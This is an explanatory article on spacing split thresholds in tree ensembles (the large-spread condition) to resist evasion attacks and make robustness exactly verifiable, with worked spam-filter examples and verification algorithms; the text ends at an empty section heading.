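# Spacing out split thresholds in tree ensembles as a defence against evasion attacks

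## Tree ensembles, evasion attacks and how robustness is measured

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are the random forest, in which the trees vote, and boosted trees, in which the model adds up the trees' scores. Both do well on tabular data, and organisations use them to filter spam, detect malware and network intrusions, catch fraud and assess loans. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that 17 of the 29 winning solutions on the blog of the contest site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost, a library for boosted trees.

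Many of these systems face people who want them to get the answer wrong. For example, a spammer can reword a message until it passes the filter. This is an evasion attack, a small change to an input, made after training, that causes a wrong prediction. How easily an ensemble can be evaded depends partly on its split thresholds, the numbers its trees compare inputs with, and one defence is to control where those thresholds lie.

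### From one tree to an ensemble

A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons. Each internal node holds one feature (a measured property of the input) and one number, the split threshold. An input goes left if its value for that feature is at most the threshold, and right otherwise. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction.

Take an invented spam filter with two features, the number of dollar signs in an email and the number of links:

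- At most 9 dollar signs:
  - at most 3 links: legitimate
  - more than 3 links: spam
- More than 9 dollar signs:
  - at most 1 link: legitimate
  - more than 1 link: spam

An email with 12 dollar signs and 7 links, written (12, 7), starts at the root and goes right because 12 is more than the threshold of 9. The next node compares the number of links with a threshold of 1. Since 7 is more than 1, the email goes right again and ends in a leaf marked "spam".

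To choose the thresholds, a training algorithm starts with all the training examples in the root, looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes (by a measure such as information gain), splits the examples there, and repeats the procedure on each of the two groups. Chen and colleagues point out that most such algorithms ignore how far the examples lie from the threshold. A split can separate the training classes well even when many examples lie very close to its threshold.

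A random forest repeats this with some randomness. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training data, and each node's feature comes from a random subset of the features. The forest predicts the class that most of its trees predict, and an odd number of trees rules out ties. With 101 trees, an attack succeeds only if at least 51 of them misclassify the input.

Boosted trees hold a real-valued score in each leaf instead of a class. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, write the raw prediction of m trees as a sum,

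T̂(x) = t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + tₘ(x),

which the model passes through an increasing function and compares with a cut-off. Suppose that three trees give an email scores of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.4, and that a total of zero or more means spam. The total is 0.2, so the email counts as spam, although two of the three trees lean the other way. A majority vote would have let it through. An attacker of a boosted model therefore has to consider how far each tree's score can move as well as how many trees can change.

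The training differs too. Boosting adds trees in sequence and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. When the algorithm builds tree number K, it looks for the tree f that minimises

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, F(xᵢ) + f(xᵢ)) + a penalty for complexity,

where F is the sum of the K − 1 trees already in place and yᵢ is the correct answer for example xᵢ. Each new tree thus works on the errors that the earlier trees left behind.

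### Attackers and their budgets

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. If adding one month to an applicant's length of employment changes the decision, the altered record is an evasion.

An attacker who can make unlimited changes can evade any useful classifier, so the definition needs a limit. The usual limit is a budget k, the largest change the attacker may make, together with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. From an input x, the attacker can reach every input z whose distance from x in that norm is at most k. Four norms are common, and which attack is smallest can depend on the norm. For example, two small changes would each move the email (12, 7) out of the "spam" leaf. The sender can remove three dollar signs and four links, which gives (9, 3),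 or only six links, which gives (12, 1).

| Norm | What it measures | Cost of moving to (9, 3) | Cost of moving to (12, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest single change | 4 | 6 |
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 7 | 6 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 5 | 6 |

The first route works better for L∞ and L2 attackers, and the second works better for L0 and L1 attackers. With a budget of 5, the L∞ and L2 attackers evade this tree and the L1 attacker fails. An L0 attacker needs a budget of only 1, because the L0 norm doesn't limit how much a single feature can change. A robustness claim therefore means little unless it specifies the norm and the value of k.

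The meaning of an attack budget also depends on the scale of the features. When features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every feature at once by up to a tenth of its range. The same budget means something quite different for raw counts of links.

### Accuracy, stability and robustness

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when nobody attacks. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "stable" and "robust" to describe behaviour under attack. A classifier is stable on an input if its prediction stays the same for every change within the attacker's budget. It is robust on an input if it is both stable and correct there. A model's robustness is the share of test inputs on which it is robust.

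Robustness requires predictions to be correct as well as stable because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable against every attacker, but useless. Even with this requirement, such a classifier can score well if one class is much more common than the others. In Webspam, a dataset of 350,000 web pages for training spam detectors, 70% of the entries belong to one class, so a classifier that always named that class would score 70% for both accuracy and robustness. Robustness figures should therefore be reported with the class balance.

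The gap between accuracy and robustness is the fragile share, the proportion of inputs that a model classifies correctly but an attacker could flip. If a filter classifies 95 of 100 emails correctly and an attacker could flip 35 of those 95, its accuracy is 95%, its robustness is 60% and its fragile share is 35%. The constant classifier has a fragile share of zero. A defence can shrink the fragile share by making correct predictions harder to flip or by misclassifying the fragile inputs even without an attack, but only the first raises robustness.

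These definitions cover every change within the budget, but an attack program tests only some of them. Any change it finds that flips a prediction proves that the input is open to evasion, but it can miss such changes, so the share of inputs that survive an attack is an upper limit on robustness. An exact figure requires verification, which proves whether any change within the budget can flip a prediction. Verification is hard in general for ordinary ensembles.

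Some experiments fix no budget. For each starting input, they look for the nearest input that the model gets wrong, and they report the average distance. A longer average distance means the model is harder to evade, but it does not give the share of inputs that would survive at any particular k.

### How ordinary ensembles fare

Cascioli and colleagues credit Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) with first showing that tree ensembles are open to evasion, in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, with 11,876 images for training and 1,990 for testing. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel is a feature with a grey value between 0 and 1.

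The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4 and misclassified 0.25% of the test images. The random forest had 80 trees and misclassified 0.20%. For comparison, the researchers trained two linear models, a neural network, a support vector machine (a classifier that weighs an input's similarity to stored examples) and a model built from groups of linear classifiers. They then took 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and, for each model and each of the four norms, searched for the smallest change that would cause an error.

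The two tree ensembles had low error rates but were the least robust models in every norm. An early version of the paper reports that an attacker had to alter a median of 8 of the 784 pixels to evade its boosted model. The distances for the tree ensembles are exact, because Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem that a commercial solver could solve. They searched only approximately for the neural network and the support vector machine, and may have missed closer evasions. The ranking of trees below the linear models is therefore firmer than their ranking below the neural network. The comparison also covers only one task, which is an easy one.

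In 2019, Chen and colleagues repeated the boosted-tree experiment with the same number of trees, depth and step size, again on 100 images. The model's accuracy was 0.998. The average distance to the nearest evasion was 0.064 in L∞ (about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white), 0.182 in L2 and 0.721 in L1. The L1 figure means that the changes to all the pixels added up to less than turning one pixel from black to white. A random forest of 1,000 trees was harder to evade, with an average L∞ distance of 0.121, but its accuracy was somewhat lower, at 0.983.

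In the same experiment, a general-purpose attack that only queries the model found evasions of the boosted trees at an average L∞ distance of 0.168, more than two and a half times the true minimum. Someone who ran only that attack would have thought the model much more robust than it was.

Ordinary tree ensembles were still vulnerable to evasion attacks in recent tests on security data. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained random forests and XGBoost models on one dataset of phishing addresses and three of network traffic. Without an attack, accuracy ranged from 0.964 to 0.999. They then averaged accuracy over ten L∞ limits on how far an attacker could shift each feature, from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. Square Attack, the strongest attack they tried, makes random changes and keeps those that push the score towards an error. It reduced average accuracy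 to between 0.184 and 0.793. On one of the traffic datasets, the random forest's accuracy was close to zero once the limit passed 0.167 standard deviations.

Measured robustness again depended on the choice of attack. Against the XGBoost model for phishing, the averaged accuracy was 0.362 under Square Attack and 0.980 under ZOO, a method that changes each feature slightly and uses the resulting change in score to estimate which way to move. A tree ensemble's score is constant between thresholds, so a slight change usually has no effect on it and ZOO moves more or less at random. These results come from single runs on 300 test inputs. The attacks also ignored links between features, such as the way packet counts constrain byte counts, so some of the evading inputs may not correspond to any possible traffic, and the figures are better evidence about the models than about what an intruder could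 achieve in practice.

### Why one small change reaches many trees

One edit can change the votes of several trees in a forest, which makes the overall vote easier to overturn than if the attacker had to change each tree's vote separately. Suppose that three trees compare the number of dollar signs in an email with 9, 9.5 and 10. A sender who cuts the dollar signs from 11 to 9 crosses all three thresholds with one edit.

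Ordinary training makes such overlaps likely, because each tree is built to split on informative features, and the same few tend to be chosen. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, trained a random forest of 100 trees on Spambase, a dataset of emails described by 57 features. Despite the random sampling used to build the forest, nine of the features appeared in at least 80 of the trees, and 22 in at least half.

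Sharing a feature would matter less if the trees split on it at different values. In the 2023 paper, Calzavara and colleagues found that in ordinary forests trained on their datasets, any two trees had thresholds on a common feature that were too close together for the attacker's budget. They attributed this to important features that recur across the forest, often with the same thresholds. One close pair is enough to count as a conflict between two trees, so the finding does not mean that most thresholds coincide.

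Successful attacks are similarly concentrated on a few features. Cascioli and colleagues generated 10,000 evasions each for MNIST and Webspam and counted how often each feature changed. In both datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions. This is partly to be expected for MNIST, because pixels at the edge of the image are blank in almost every digit, but Webspam has no equivalent of these pixels. They then restricted the attacker, across ten datasets, to the features that earlier evasions had changed most often, on average 17% of the total. The restricted attacker still succeeded on about 90% of the inputs for which any evasion existed.

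In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues proposed the large-spread ensemble as a defence. It is trained so that thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than 2k apart. A change of at most k to one feature can then cross that feature's thresholds in only one tree, so the attacker has to change a different feature to mislead another tree.

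## The large-spread condition and what it implies for an attacker

### The definition

To find an ensemble's spread, take every pair of different trees and every feature that both trees use. Measure the distance from each threshold on that feature in one tree to each threshold on it in the other. The spread is the smallest of all these distances. In the 2023 paper, Calzavara and colleagues define it as

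ψ(T) = min |v − v′|, over all thresholds v and v′ on the same feature in different trees of T.

The ensemble T is large-spread for an attacker with budget k if ψ(T) > 2k.

Suppose three trees compare the number of dollar signs in an email with 4, 10 and 17, and share no other feature. The distances between these thresholds are 6, 7 and 13, so the spread is 6 and the condition holds for every budget below 3. Whoever trains the model picks one budget, and the condition then also holds for all smaller budgets but gives no assurance about larger ones. The inequality is strict, although the slides of a 2023 talk by Calzavara and colleagues give the distance as "at least 2k".

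The definition compares thresholds only across trees. A single tree may split on dollar signs at 9, 9.5 and 10, because an edit that crosses all three thresholds still changes only one vote. A model with just one tree is therefore large-spread for every budget, since it has no second tree to compare. Such a tree can still be very easy to evade, so the condition does not by itself measure robustness.

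The large-spread condition is the same for L∞, L1 and L2 attackers with the same k. Thresholds are single numbers, so the distance between two of them is the same in all three norms. An L1 or L2 attacker who changes only one feature can also move it as far as an L∞ attacker can.

The L0 norm counts how many features differ, so the L0 distance between two thresholds is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. For an attacker who may change one feature, the large-spread condition requires this distance to exceed 2, which is impossible. Under this definition, an ensemble is therefore large-spread for an L0 attacker only if no two trees share a feature.

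Against an L0 attacker, no two trees can share a feature. This requirement is severe but necessary, because the attacker can change a feature by any amount. Raising the number of dollar signs from 0 to 1,000, for example, crosses thresholds at 10 and 500 with one edit. The constructions in the two papers are consistent with this reading. In their paper on boosted trees, Calzavara and colleagues assume that each feature can affect at most one tree when they treat L0 attackers, and one of their proofs about these attackers gives every tree its own features. The Webspam data has 254 features, so 101 trees that shared none would have two or three each.

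The requirement is less strict if the attacker can alter only some of the features. For a dataset of Twitter spam accounts, Calzavara and colleagues apply the L0 condition only to features that a spammer can change easily, which earlier research had put at 8 of the 15. The other seven can then appear in any number of trees. To handle features on different scales, the researchers divide the distance between two thresholds by the feature's standard deviation.

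### Each feature can affect only one tree

The condition has a factor of 2 because the attacker can move a feature's value up or down. If feature f of an input x has value x_f, an attacker with a budget of k can move it anywhere from x_f − k to x_f + k, an interval of length 2k. A comparison with a threshold v can change only if v lies in this interval.

Now suppose that the interval contains a threshold v from one tree and a threshold v′ from another. Then

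|v − v′| ≤ |v − x_f| + |x_f − v′| ≤ k + k = 2k,

which contradicts the large-spread condition. At most one tree, then, has thresholds on f within the attacker's reach. Every other tree's comparisons with f come out the same whatever the attacker does to that feature. For an L0 attacker the result is immediate, since only one tree uses f at all.

The input determines which tree, if any, the attacker can affect. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of two trees with thresholds of 12 and 17 on the same feature and an attacker with a budget of 2. If the input's value is 14, the attacker can lower it to 12 and change the result of the comparison in the first tree. If the value is 16, the attacker can raise it past 17 and change the result in the second. If the value is 15, the attacker can change neither result, because the value can only be moved between 13, which is still above 12, and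 17, which still passes the test "at most 17".

To change a tree's prediction, an attacker has to change the outcome of at least one of its comparisons, and sometimes several that involve different features. Under the large-spread condition, changing a feature can alter comparisons in at most one tree, so the attacker has to change at least r features to flip r trees.

### Overturning a majority vote

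Suppose that a forest has m trees, with m odd, and that c of them classify the input correctly. An attacker has to leave at most (m − 1)/2 correct votes, so the number of trees to flip is at least

r = c − (m − 1)/2.

The condition gives strong protection on inputs where the trees largely agree and almost none where the vote is close. If a forest of 101 trees is unanimous, the attacker has to flip 51 of them, which means changing at least 51 features. If the vote is 70 to 31, the attacker has to change at least 20. If it is 51 to 50, changing a single feature may be enough.

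How hard it is for an attacker to make 51 changes depends on the norm. Calzavara and colleagues show how the sizes of the changes combine when the changes to different trees involve separate features. In L0 and L1 the sizes add up. In L2 the total is the square root of the sum of the squares, and in L∞ it is the largest size. Suppose each of 51 trees flips when a different feature moves by 0.2. Flipping all of them takes a total change of 51 in L0, 10.2 in L1, about 1.43 in L2 and 0.2 in L∞. With a limit of 2, the L∞ and L2 attackers succeed and the L1 attacker fails. An L0 attacker would have to be able to change 51 features.

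The same separation of features also helps the attacker in one respect. Every feature in the smallest change that flips tree A crosses a threshold in A, so it can't cross one in tree B. The same is true with the trees swapped. The attacker can therefore flip both trees by making both changes together, provided that their total size is within the attacker's limit. This can fail in an ordinary ensemble, because one tree may flip only if a feature goes up and another only if the same feature goes down.

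In a large-spread forest, an L∞ attacker can combine attacks on individual trees into a perturbation no larger than the largest of them, and so can flip every vulnerable tree at once. The forest is therefore robust on an input exactly when more than half of its trees are individually robust there. An ordinary forest with the same number of robust trees on that input would do at least as well, and might do better if attacks on some of the other trees interfered with each other. Any gain against an L∞ attacker must come from making fewer trees vulnerable on each input. Spacing can achieve this, since a feature that is a weak point in many trees of an ordinary forest can be a weak point in at most one tree of a large-spread forest.

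### The bound for boosted trees

The argument about features and trees depends only on thresholds, so it holds for boosted models too. An attacker who changes q features can alter the scores of at most q trees. But the trees' scores differ in size, so the number of trees that change no longer decides the outcome.

Calzavara and colleagues measure the damage by the adversarial gain, which is how far a tree's score moves towards the wrong class when the attacker pushes the input into a different leaf. By changing q features, the attacker can shift the model's total by at most the sum of the q largest gains. If the total lies a distance M from the cut-off and no tree's gain exceeds g, the attacker needs to change at least M/g features.

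This bound can be weak. If a spam email's total is 1.25 above the cut-off and no tree offers a gain of more than 0.1, the sender has to change at least 13 features. But if one tree offers a gain of 1.0 and another offers 0.5, changing two features may be enough, even if the model has 500 trees.

Unequal gains also give the attacker a harder choice. In a forest, every flipped vote counts the same, so the attacker does best to flip the trees that need the smallest changes. In an example from the paper on boosted trees, one tree gives the input (9.1, 0.1) a score of 0.2, and a higher score favours the wrong class. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the score to 0.3, while adding 5 to the second raises it to 0.8. The smaller change may be enough if the other trees supply the rest of the increase, or it may waste some of the attacker's budget.

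### Three small ensembles

Three trees with one split each are enough to show that the condition can help, make no difference or do harm. The budget in these examples is 2, so thresholds on a shared feature must be more than 4 apart.

Suppose all three trees vote "spam" if an email has more than 10 dollar signs. A spam email has 11 dollar signs, 6 links and 21 words in capitals. Removing one dollar sign flips all three votes. Now suppose two of the trees are replaced, one with a tree that votes "spam" above 5 links and the other with one that votes "spam" above 20 capitalised words. No two trees share a feature, so the forest is large-spread for every norm and budget. The sender can still flip the dollar-sign tree by removing one dollar sign, but the other two trees outvote it.

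How much an attacker must change an email to evade the new forest depends on the norm used to measure the change and on how close the email is to the new thresholds. The table compares the email (11, 6, 21) with (11, 8, 30), which has more links and capitals.

| Norm | Old forest, either email | New forest, (11, 6, 21) | New forest, (11, 8, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
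| L1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| L2 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

An attacker who can change only one feature now fails on both emails. An L∞ attacker can still disguise (11, 6, 21) as easily as before, since removing one dollar sign and one link is no larger a change in L∞ distance than removing one dollar sign. The same attacker can no longer disguise (11, 8, 30), because that would require removing three links. This assumes that links and capitals help to identify spam. If they don't, the two new trees will misclassify many emails, and robustness will fall along with accuracy.

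Spacing thresholds out along a single feature can achieve nothing. Suppose the three trees vote "spam" above 5, 10 and 15 dollar signs. The thresholds are 5 apart, so the forest is large-spread. A majority takes two votes, so the forest labels an email spam exactly when it has more than 10 dollar signs.

A single split at 10 classifies every possible email the same way as the three spaced trees, and so do three trees that all split at 10. All three models therefore have the same accuracy and the same robustness against any attacker. With spaced thresholds, the sender of an email with 11 dollar signs can flip only one tree, but the vote on that email is 2 to 1, so flipping one tree is enough to change the result. An odd number of one-split trees that all point the same way on one feature gives the same result as a single split at their median threshold, so spacing the thresholds affects robustness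 only if it moves the median.

The third example comes from Calzavara and colleagues, who use it to explain why ordinary ensembles are hard to analyse. It also shows how close thresholds can protect an ensemble. Three trees split feature 1 at 10, 12 and 17, and the input's value is 11, which the attacker can move to any value from 9 to 13. In a version with one split per tree, the first tree is correct for values above 10, and the other two are correct for values up to their thresholds. The attacker can flip the first tree by lowering the value to 10 or below, or the second by raising it above 12. No value does both, so at least two trees are always correct and the ensemble is robust on this input.

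The thresholds 10 and 12 are too close together for a large-spread ensemble. One remedy is to replace the tree that splits at 12 with a tree on feature 2 that is correct for values above 5. The remaining thresholds on feature 1 are 7 apart, so the condition holds. But if the input's value for feature 2 is 6, the attacker can now lower both features by 1 and flip two trees. This perturbation has size 1 in L∞, 1.41 in L2 and 2 in L1, all within the budget, so the replacement makes a previously robust ensemble vulnerable on this input.

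Another remedy is to set the thresholds on feature 1 at 9, 14 and 19. The attacker can then reach only the threshold at 9, and the ensemble stays robust on the input. The condition's effect on robustness therefore depends partly on how the training algorithm satisfies it.

In deeper trees, changing the same feature can move two trees' predictions in opposite directions, because what a comparison implies about the class can depend on the comparisons above it. The example doesn't show how often such conflicts protect real ensembles.

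### Where a gain is more likely

The examples rule out a general theorem that large-spread ensembles are more robust than ordinary ones. In the 2023 paper, Calzavara and colleagues state that large-spread ensembles are more robust, but they base this on their experiments rather than a proof. Their main aim was to make robustness practical to verify, and they call the increase in robustness an "interesting byproduct". In the paper on boosted trees, they report a few cases in which the large-spread model was less robust, and attribute them to its smaller size.

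The theory supports the defence most clearly against attackers who can change only a few features, or whose changes are limited in total size. A spammer who can alter five properties of a message cannot overturn a unanimous vote of 101 trees if each property affects at most one tree. The theory supports the defence least against an L∞ attacker, who is limited only by the size of the largest change and so can make 51 small changes as easily as one. The forest withstands that attacker only if most of its trees cannot be flipped individually within the limit.

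The defence should suit data with many informative features, because the trees can use different features without becoming much less accurate. Having many such features matters more when the budget is large compared with a feature's range. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.015, the largest that Calzavara and colleagues used for three of their four datasets in 2023, up to 34 trees can each have a threshold on the feature. With a budget of 0.1, only five can. If that feature carries most of the information, the remaining trees have to use weaker ones and will make more mistakes. A vote that used to be 101 to 0 might then become 70 to 31, which would reduce the minimum number of features an attacker must change from 51 to 20.

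The values a feature takes also matter. To explain their results, Calzavara and colleagues compared which features the ordinary and large-spread forests relied on. On REWEMA, a malware dataset with 630 features, the ordinary forests gave a lot of weight to a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests relied more on categorical and ordinal ones. On Webspam, both kinds of forest favoured numerical features with many distinct values, but the ordinary forests also used some features whose values were mostly at or near 0, while the large-spread forests relied more on features with more scattered values. The researchers argue that scattered values make a feature harder to attack because an attacker has to change it more to cross a threshold.

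Thresholds are easiest to space out on a feature that is always 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.015, an attacker can't move the feature from 0 past even a threshold of 0.02. More than 30 trees could split it at points between 0 and 1 that are all more than 0.03 apart and too far from either value for the attacker to cross. These splits would all separate the unaltered data in the same way, so spacing them out wouldn't reduce accuracy. Spacing is much harder for features with most of their values near 0, because their useful thresholds are close together and moving them apart puts some where they separate the classes poorly.

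Scattered values offer no protection against an L0 attacker, for whom changing a 0 to a 1 counts the same as any other change. The comparison of features also does not show how much of the gain on these two datasets comes from the distance between trees. If the large-spread forests are more robust mainly because they rely on features that are harder to attack, an ordinary forest restricted to those features might gain much of the same robustness.

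## How spacing makes robustness exactly checkable

The main purpose of the large-spread condition is to make robustness fast to verify. Verifying a large-spread voting forest takes little more than one pass through the trees, whereas verifying an ordinary ensemble can take so long that the researcher has to give up.

### Why ordinary ensembles are hard to verify

The trees of an ordinary ensemble share features, so a change that misleads one tree may correct another, and a verifier can't check the trees one at a time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an evasion is NP-complete for ensembles that add up scores. This means that a proposed evasion is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case.

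Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes a feature that counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a tree with three levels of comparisons. A clause fails for only one combination of values, which in this example is A false, B true and C false. The leaf for that combination has a score of −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf has a score of 1.

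With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all has a total score of 13. If any clause fails, the total is at most 12 − 13 = −1. An attacker who starts from a negative total and can move every feature between 0 and 1 therefore succeeds only by finding an input that satisfies the whole formula. The construction also works for a majority vote. Each clause gets a tree that votes "yes" if the clause holds, and 12 more trees always vote "no", so a "yes" majority needs all 13 clauses to hold.

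Every threshold in this construction is 0.5, so two clauses that mention the same variable produce trees with a spread of zero. The large-spread condition excludes such ensembles whatever the attacker's budget.

Later work, which Calzavara and colleagues cite, extended most of the result to trees with a single split. Boosted one-split trees facing an L∞ attacker are an exception, because each feature adds its own amount to the total and a verifier can find the worst value of each feature independently.

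### What a timeout does to a robustness figure

Verification is NP-hard in the worst case. Many inputs are easy to verify in practice, but others take too long. Suppose a verifier has at most ten seconds for each of 1,000 emails. It proves 700 robust, finds 200 that the model misclassifies or an attacker could flip, and runs out of time on 100. The model's robustness is then between 70% and 80%. The unresolved emails may well be unusual, so the results for the other 900 can't reliably narrow that range.

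Such ranges can be too wide for any comparison. In the boosted-tree experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, the robustness of an ordinary Webspam model under one L∞ budget was somewhere between 0.61 and 0.97. For L0 attackers on the same dataset, the robustness check exceeded the ten-second limit on more than 90% of the inputs, and they reported no figure for the ordinary model.

Allowing more time doesn't always help. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model by adding evading images to its training data, and their solver had not finished searching for the smallest evasion after a day on a six-core machine. They instead used the best evasion it found in an hour, which gives only an upper limit on the true distance. A model that is slow to verify isn't necessarily robust. This one was harder to evade than the original in L0 but easier in the other three norms.

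Some verifiers save time by approximating. They prove many inputs robust but wrongly flag some robust inputs as vulnerable, so their robustness figures are lower bounds.

### Two exact verifiers for ordinary ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues compared their tools with two existing methods. One is the mixed-integer programme of Kantchelian and colleagues, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each distinct threshold has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input falls below it and 0 otherwise. Each leaf has a variable that equals 1 if the altered input ends there.

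Constraints keep these variables consistent. For thresholds of 9, 9.5 and 10 dollar signs, they require

p₉ ≤ p₉.₅ ≤ p₁₀,

because an email below the first threshold is also below the other two. Further constraints allow one active leaf per tree, tie it to the comparisons above it, and put the total score on the wrong side of the cut-off. The solver then minimises the distance from the original input, and the input is robust if the minimum exceeds k.

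To find the minimum, the solver fixes some variables, works out how good an evasion the remaining choices could give, and drops any branch that can't beat the best evasion found so far. The method covers all four norms and can handle links between features, such as a rule that exactly one of several categories applies. But the number of branches can grow very quickly with the size of the ensemble.

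The other method is SILVA, a verifier that Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella published in 2020. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. In SILVA, each set is a box, which gives every feature a range of values. When a threshold cuts through a box, one part goes to the left branch and the other to the right. The verifier has to follow both, so the number of parts can multiply from tree to tree.

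The inputs within an L∞ budget form a box, so SILVA is exact for that norm. The inputs within an L1 or L2 budget don't, and the smallest box around them includes changes that exceed the budget. SILVA can therefore raise false alarms for those norms, and Calzavara and colleagues used it only for L∞.

### Voting forests: the cheapest majority

Because each feature can affect at most one tree in a large-spread forest, a verifier can analyse the trees separately and combine the results. CARVE, the tool that Calzavara and colleagues wrote for voting forests, works as follows for a forest of m trees:

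1. Classify the unaltered input. If the forest gets it wrong, the input is not robust.
2. In each tree, find the cheapest change that moves the input to a leaf with the wrong class. A tree that is already wrong costs nothing. If no wrong leaf is within the budget k, the cost is infinite.
3. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have a finite cost, the input is robust.
4. Otherwise, sort the costs and take the (m + 1)/2 smallest.
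5. Combine them by the rule for the norm: the sum for L0 and L1, the square root of the sum of squares for L2, and the largest for L∞. The input is robust if the result exceeds k, and otherwise it is not.

For step 2, the comparisons on the path to a leaf limit the values of the features they test. The distance to a leaf is the size of the smallest change that brings the input within those limits. In the two-feature spam filter described earlier, the email (12, 7) is at L1 distances of 7 and 6 from the two "legitimate" leaves, so the smallest L1 change that flips that tree is 6.

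Suppose a large-spread forest of five trees correctly labels an email as spam by four votes to one, and the attacker has a budget of 2.5. Suppose also that the smallest change for each tree involves a single feature, so its size is the same in L1, L2 and L∞.

| Tree | Vote on the email | Cheapest way to get a "legitimate" vote | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | legitimate | no change needed | 0 |
| B | spam | remove one dollar sign | 1 |
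| C | spam | remove two links | 2 |
| D | spam | shorten the average sentence by 2.4 words | 2.4 |
| E | spam | nothing within the budget | infinite |

A majority takes three trees, and the three smallest perturbations needed have sizes 0, 1 and 2. Their combined size is 2 in L∞, about 2.24 in L2 and 3 in L1. The email is therefore robust against the L1 attacker, but the L∞ and L2 attackers can evade the forest.

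The same procedure would give wrong answers on an ordinary forest. Take three trees that vote "spam" above 9, 9.5 and 10 dollar signs, and suppose fractional values are possible. For an email with 11 dollar signs, flipping each tree separately requires lowering the value by 2, 1.5 and 1. The two smallest changes add up to 2.5 in L1, so the procedure would classify the email as robust to changes of up to 2. But lowering the value to 9.5 flips two trees at once, with a change of only 1.5. The procedure could also report an attack that doesn't exist, by combining one change that raises a feature with another that lowers the same feature.

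CARVE runs in O(N + m log m) time, where N is the number of nodes in the whole forest. Walking through the trees takes O(N) and sorting the costs takes O(m log m). A simpler version would store limits for all d features at every node and take O(Nd + m log m). CARVE avoids the factor d by keeping one running set of limits and one running cost. Each step down a tree changes the limits on one feature, so CARVE updates only that feature's share of the cost.

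This makes a large difference for images. A forest of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes, including leaves, so with 784 pixels the simpler version would handle up to about 10 million limits.

### Boosted trees: gains and costs

For each leaf that the attacker can reach, CARVE-GBM, the version for boosted trees, records how far the input must move to get there and how much that move shifts the tree's score towards the wrong class (the adversarial gain).

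The strongest attack chooses at most one leaf per tree, keeps the combined perturbation within k, and maximises the total gain. If this largest gain, Γ, is too small to move the score across the cut-off, the input is robust. For a positive-class input with score s and cut-off τ, the test is s − Γ ≥ τ.

If an L∞ attacker can reach each of several leaves in different trees separately, it can also reach them all at once, so CARVE-GBM takes the reachable leaf with the highest gain in each tree and adds up the gains. This takes O(N) time, linear in the size of the model.

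An L0 or L1 attacker has a limit on the total perturbation across all trees, so using more of it on one tree leaves less for the others. Choosing the best attack is therefore a form of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each leaf is an item whose value is its gain and whose weight is the size of the perturbation needed to reach it, and at most one item can be taken from each tree.

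Calzavara and colleagues solve it by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from smaller cases. Let B(i, q) be the largest gain available from the first i trees at a total cost of at most q. B(0, q) is zero, and

B(i, q) = max { B(i − 1, q), max over leaves j of tree i with cⱼ ≤ q of [B(i − 1, q − cⱼ) + gⱼ] },

where cⱼ is the cost of leaf j and gⱼ its gain. The first option leaves tree i alone. The second pays for one of its leaves and spends the remaining budget as well as possible on the earlier trees.

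Suppose an L0 attacker can change three features of a spam email whose score is 0.85 above the cut-off. The model has three trees, which share no features:

- In tree 1, changing one feature gains 0.2 and changing two gains 0.5.
- In tree 2, changing one feature gains 0.3.
- In tree 3, changing two features gains 0.6.

| Trees considered | 0 features | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
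| Tree 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trees 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Trees 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The last entry is the larger of two totals. Leaving tree 3 alone gives 0.8. Using two features on tree 3 gains 0.6, and the best use of the third adds 0.3, for a total of 0.9. This is more than 0.85, so the email is not robust. With a limit of two features, the largest gain is 0.6, so the email is robust.

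The running time is O(m · k · 2ᴰ), where D is the depth of the deepest tree, because the program checks up to 2ᴰ leaves for each entry. In L1 the costs are usually not whole numbers, so the program multiplies them by a power of ten. A budget of 0.15 needs about 150 columns at three decimal places and 150,000 at six. If the program keeps fewer decimals than the data requires, it rounds costs down and the budget up. With this rounding it never misses an attack but may flag some robust inputs as vulnerable, so the result is exact only with enough precision.

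### Why some boosted cases remain hard

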